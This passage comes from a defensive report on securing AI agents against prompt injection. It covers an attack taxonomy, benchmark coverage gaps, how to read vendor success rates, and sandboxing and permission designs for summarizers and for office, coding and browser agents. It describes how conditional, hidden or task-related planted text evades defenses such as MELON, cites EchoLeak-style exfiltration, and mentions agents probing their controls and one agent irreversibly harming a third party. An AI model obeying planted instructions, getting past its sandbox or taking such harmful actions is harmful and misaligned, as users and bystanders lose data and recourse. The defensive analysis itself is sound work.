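| Source label | Untrusted source | Trusted source | Rules that restrict only untrusted text |
| Fragmentation | One planted text | Several texts that work together | A filter that checks each document separately |
| Visibility | The user can see it | Hidden from the user | A person who reviews the source |
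| Interpretability | Readable as written | Needs decoding or translation | A detector that can't read a code the agent can |
| Conditionality | Always active | Active only under a condition | A trial run that doesn't meet the condition |
| Agent state | Affects this session | Changes memory, skills or settings | Deleting the original text |
| Topic | Unrelated to the task | Related to the task | A filter that removes whatever doesn't fit the task |
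| Intended effect | Changes which actions the agent takes | Changes only their contents | A check of tool names and their order |
| Original task | Disrupts it | Leaves it complete | A check that the user got the right answer |

The categories depend on the user's request and the system as well as on the planted text. They matter for choosing a defense because, for example, MELON can miss a conditional attack. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, so planted text that takes effect only if the user asks to pay an invoice does nothing in that run. The two runs then differ, as they would with no attack present, and MELON lets the payment through.

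Nine dimensions with two categories each give $2^9 = 512$ combinations, but a specification rules many of them out. In the specifications for S and A, the outsider writes only to untrusted sources and neither version has memory. This fixes two of the dimensions and leaves $2^7 = 128$ combinations for A. S also has no tools, so an attacker can change only the contents of its output, which leaves 64 combinations for S. If the company gave A a memory, its number of combinations would double, and the team would need a defense that controls what the assistant stores.

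### How to read a vendor's robustness figure

Chang and colleagues used the taxonomy to classify the attacks in nine benchmarks, including AgentDojo, WASP and a set of attacks on stored memory. Most of the benchmarks covered only a small part of it. Their typical attack was a single visible text in plain language, with no condition and no lasting effect on the agent. Even a large benchmark can have little variety, as in LLMail-Inject, which contains 208,095 different attacks from a public contest but only four scenarios.

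Testing all 512 combinations would be a huge task, so the researchers checked pairs of dimensions. Nine dimensions form 36 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of categories, such as "hidden and conditional". Of these 144 combinations, 19 (13.2%) appeared in none of the nine benchmarks. Where both categories come from the table's third column, 15 of 36 combinations were missing, compared with only 4 of the other 108.

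The 13% understates the problem for a buyer, because a combination counts as tested if any of the nine benchmarks includes it. A vendor who reports results on a single benchmark has tested far fewer combinations. Some gaps are easy to fill, since anyone can encode an existing attack, but testing an attack on memory requires an agent that has memory.

To test whether the gaps matter, the researchers took 40 office tasks from AgentDojo, each with one attack, and had a language model rewrite the attacks. The new attacks were conditional, related to the user's task, and aimed only at changing the contents of an action or answer. The agent ran on GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model. None of the original attacks succeeded, with or without a defense.

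| Configuration | Rewritten attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed during those attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 17.5% | Not stated |
| MELON | 20% | Not stated |
| DeBERTa, a small detector | 7.5% | 40% |
| PromptArmor, a language model that removes planted instructions | 7.5% | 90% |
| CaMeL | 2.5% | 27.5% |

The results for MELON and no defense differ by one attack in 40 cases. The rewriting sometimes changed the user's request too, so the type of attack may not explain the whole increase. Still, a vendor could have tested any of these configurations on the original 40 cases and truthfully reported that no attacks succeeded.

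Suppose a vendor does report zero successes in 40 cases. Even for attacks of exactly that kind, the true rate could be about 7%. The buyer should then compare the tested categories with those in their own specification. If 70% of the attacks on version A resembled the tested ones and succeeded 1% of the time, while the other 30% succeeded 17.5% of the time, the overall rate would be

$$0.7 \times 1\% + 0.3 \times 17.5\% \approx 6\%.$$

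An attacker who knows which categories the vendor skipped will use those, so 17.5% is the safer planning figure.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards institute NIST, reports that attacks developed for a particular model can succeed far more often than existing ones. CAISI tested an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model on one set of tasks, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back. The model dates from October 2024, so these rates are out of date.

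CAISI also repeated five attacks 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. That average combined very different harms, from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. The malicious program had a high success rate. Stealing and deleting the user's largest files had a low one, but would do far more damage than the email. A buyer should therefore ask for separate results for each harm in their specification, along with the number of attempts and whether the attacker could adapt to the product.

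### Setting security against usefulness

A good security figure can hide a product that barely works. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, propose a model called D-SEC that scores both. It treats attackers and ordinary users as separate groups. Each person has a session that may include several attempts or requests, and attackers can learn from every response. A defense's score is

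$$V_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,Q + \lambda\,R$$

where $Q$ is the share of attackers who never succeed during their session, $R$ is the share of ordinary sessions in which the defense blocks nothing, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the weight the developer gives to usefulness.

Zhang and colleagues' results for task tampering can serve as an example, with their benign completion rate in place of $R$. Suppose the company cares three times as much about security as about completed tasks, so $\lambda = 0.25$. The table compares an attacker who gets one try with one who gets 20, assuming independent tries.

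| Defense | Attackers who fail, 1 try | Attackers who fail, 20 tries | Ordinary tasks completed | Score, 1 try | Score, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 2% | 95.3% | 86 | 26 |
| DRIFT, isolator only | 93.4% | 26% | 98.0% | 95 | 44 |
| CaMeL | 98.7% | 77% | 13.3% | 77 | 61 |
| Switching the agent off | 100% | 100% | 0% | 75 | 75 |

If the attacker gets one try, DRIFT's isolator is clearly the best choice. If the attacker gets 20, CaMeL scores higher than the isolator, but switching the agent off scores higher than both. CaMeL doesn't come first at any value of $\lambda$, because it finishes only one task in eight, which is hardly more useful than having no agent. With 20 tries, switching the agent off is best when $\lambda$ is below about 0.43, and DRIFT's isolator is best above that. CaMeL completed many more tasks in other tests, so this result applies only to the policies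 that Zhang and colleagues wrote for it. Real tries are also rarely independent, and attackers who adapt could do better than in the table.

Pfister and colleagues at the security company Lakera collected their own data with Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a password out of a language model. In late 2024 they randomly assigned players to different models, tasks and defenses, and gathered 279,675 prompts. The models are old and most of the attacks were direct, so the success rates are weak evidence about a current office assistant, but three of the findings concern design.

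Narrower applications were harder to attack. Players got through fewer levels when the model's job was to summarize than when it was a general chatbot. Combining defenses also helped, because only 14.5% of the attacks in a test of three defenses triggered all three. Ending a session after three blocked prompts stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past every defense. For version A, that would mean blocking a sender after a few flagged emails, but an outsider with many addresses can get around that.

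The researchers also found that a defense's measured disruption to legitimate use depends on which ordinary requests a developer tests. Defenses that rarely blocked everyday prompts were much more likely to block 60 legitimate prompts written to resemble attacks. A team testing version A should therefore include genuine emails that contain instructions, such as a request to forward an invoice to accounts. Counting blocked requests can also miss some of the disruption, because strict system prompts made the models' answers shorter and changed their content even when the models didn't refuse.

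### Four systems

The table applies the first two steps of the procedure to four kinds of system.

| System | What outsiders can write | What the task needs | What to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizer of public pages | Every page it reads | Fetching the pages the user chose | Private files, memory, a free choice of further pages |
| Office assistant, S and A | Emails, attachments, comments on shared files | Reading relevant mail; for A, sending a requested message or making a requested edit | Remote images and links; for A, any tool the request doesn't involve |
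| Coding agent | Issues, comments, web pages, public packages | Reading and editing one project, running its tests | Other projects, permanent keys, open internet access |
| Browser agent | Pages, advertisements, reviews and comments | One or two websites, perhaps with a login | Logins to every other site |

**The summarizer of public pages** has nothing private to leak except the user's question, so its main risk is a false or slanted summary. One measure worth building is to summarize each page in a separate model call and have ordinary code print the page's address beside the result. A hostile page can then distort only its own summary. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, similarly recommends requiring agents to show where the key parts of an answer came from. The code has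 to supply the address because planted text can include an instruction to omit it, as the EchoLeak email did. The drawback is that the model can't compare pages directly.

A detector adds little here. The models that Khodayari and colleagues tested followed only 1.6% of the injections found on real pages, and a false price or a biased review may contain no command to detect. A detector would probably also flag articles about prompt injection, which made up most of the phrase matches in Google's scan. The remaining harm is that a page's owner can lie and a hurried reader may believe the summary.

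**The office assistant** needs a different measure for each version. For S, the team should display summaries as plain text, which closes the route EchoLeak used without reducing the number of tasks S completes. Even with this change, S can still give the user a false budget figure. A list of banned phrases would add little, because EchoLeak's email never mentioned AI and read like a message to a person.

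For A, the most valuable measure is a set of permissions that the software writes from the user's request before the model reads any mail. If the user asks for a summary to go to the manager, A can send one message to the manager and nothing else. A fixed list of permitted tools adds little because the attacker needs the same tools as the user. Such a list let through most of the harmful calls that Aljumaily and colleagues tested. Even with permissions written from the request, an attacker can still make A send the right person a message with the wrong contents in the user's name. The team can reduce this risk by having code copy important figures from the finance team's spreadsheet.

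**A coding agent** runs programs, so without limits its worst action is almost anything its user's computer can do. In Anthropic's published design for Claude Code, auto mode uses a classifier that caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did, so asking the user every time adds little. But auto mode's probes and classifier are language-model defenses, so they belong to step 4. The classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. If 20 different commands each had an independent 11% chance of getting through, at least one would get through about 90% of the time.

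The measure worth building is a sandbox with no network access by default and short-lived credentials for a single project. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommended much the same for riskier agents in August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the agency told organizations not to rely only on safeguards built into a model or framework. DIGIT reports that the NCSC ranks network restrictions on four levels, from unrestricted access to a locally run model with no outside connection. Most coding agents need a level in between, such as access to an approved list of package sites.

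With these limits, the agent that exposed private projects after reading the GitHub issue could have reached only the public project. The sandbox can fail, and the NCSC warned that agents may discover weaknesses in the controls around them. A larger problem is that even if the sandbox works, people will run the agent's code elsewhere. Planted text could make the agent add a malicious package or weaken a security check, so someone has to review the change before it leaves the sandbox.

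**A browser agent** is harder to limit by code because its tool calls may specify only where to click, whereas a mail tool's call includes the recipient. When Chang and colleagues classified two benchmarks for agents that operate a screen, they couldn't tell whether an attack changed the agent's actions or only their contents, because the benchmarks recorded generic clicks and keystrokes. A monitor that receives only a click can't distinguish a purchase from a search without interpreting the page, which the attacker may have written.

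The most useful measure is therefore to give the agent a separate browser profile that is logged in only to the sites the task needs, which limits what a click can do. The NCSC counts logged-in sessions, keys and other credentials toward the damage a compromised agent can cause. An agent comparing hotel prices needs no logins. Some tasks become slower because the user has to log in first.

A list of trusted websites adds little protection, because attackers can post reviews and comments on trusted sites. Choi and colleagues used such posts to make three web agents click the wrong element. An agent can also still take a bad action on the right site, such as ordering the wrong product from a shop where the user is logged in. Unpredictable names for page elements make forged buttons less effective, and the site's own confirmation page gives the user a chance to check the order. Anthropic's browser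 tests of auto mode suggest that the remaining rate of successful attacks can be low, though the attackers hadn't adapted to the newer models.

### Should anyone deploy high-risk agents?

In the strictest official guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies say that organizations should, for now, use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. They ask organizations to prioritize containment and the ability to undo actions over efficiency, and to consider whether a simpler tool or a shorter process would do the job. One reason they give is that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to reliably validate an agent's security.

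Agents can also cause harm without an attacker. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to fulfil its user's request, and then couldn't undo it. The agency also advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks. David C writes that if a system can't tolerate the risk that remains after all the safeguards, it may not be a good use of a language model.

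The argument for deploying agents starts with the benefits lost by waiting. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, says that many US government agencies could get enormous value from agents but don't use them because of a cautious culture and fears about security. When CAISI (2026) asked companies and researchers for advice on securing agents, it likewise warned that the risks could slow adoption and undermine consumers' confidence, as well as affect public safety.

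In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the NCSC's Dave Chismon warns that defenders may fall behind because attackers can use agents freely, while defenders have to avoid breaking their own systems. He suggests automating the lowest-risk actions first, which often means having the agent advise a person.

People also make mistakes, including paying false invoices, so an agent doesn't have to be perfect to be worth using. A rough calculation shows what the decision depends on. Suppose an agent handles 98% of requests, each of which would otherwise take $5 of an employee's time, and one request in 1,000 contains an attack. If a share $s$ of attacks succeed and each success costs $L$, the agent saves money when

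$$0.98 \times \$5 > 0.001 \times s \times L.$$

With $s = 6.6\%$, the attack success rate for DRIFT's isolator, the agent is worth using unless a successful attack costs more than about $74,000. If attackers adapt and succeed half the time, the limit falls to $9,800. A false invoice for $20,000 falls between these limits, so whether the agent is worth using would depend on a success rate that nobody can measure reliably in advance. But if ordinary code caps each payment at $5,000, and each attack can trigger only one payment, the agent is worth using in both cases. The calculation leaves out harms that are hard to price or repair, such as the leak of a merger contract. It also uses an average, which hides the risk that one planted text works on every copy of the same agent, in which case a company could lose many years of savings in a day.

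Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* describes advice to start with small pilots that have clearly defined tasks, and never to give an agent unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. Few supporters of deployment would object to that. The two sides disagree mainly about whether limits enforced by code can make a high-risk use low-risk. They can when the limits cover every serious harm, as with a payment cap or a lack of network access, but not when the harm lies in the contents of an action the user wants.

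For the office assistant, a strict reading of the international guidance would rule out even version S if the mailbox contains the merger contract. The company could block the assistant from reading the folder that holds the contract and use S for ordinary mail. It could then try version A with a few employees, allow A to send messages only to recipients named in the request, and require a person to check any figure that leads to a payment. An agent that pays supplier invoices based on the suppliers' own emails, with no cap and no independent record, shouldn't be used.
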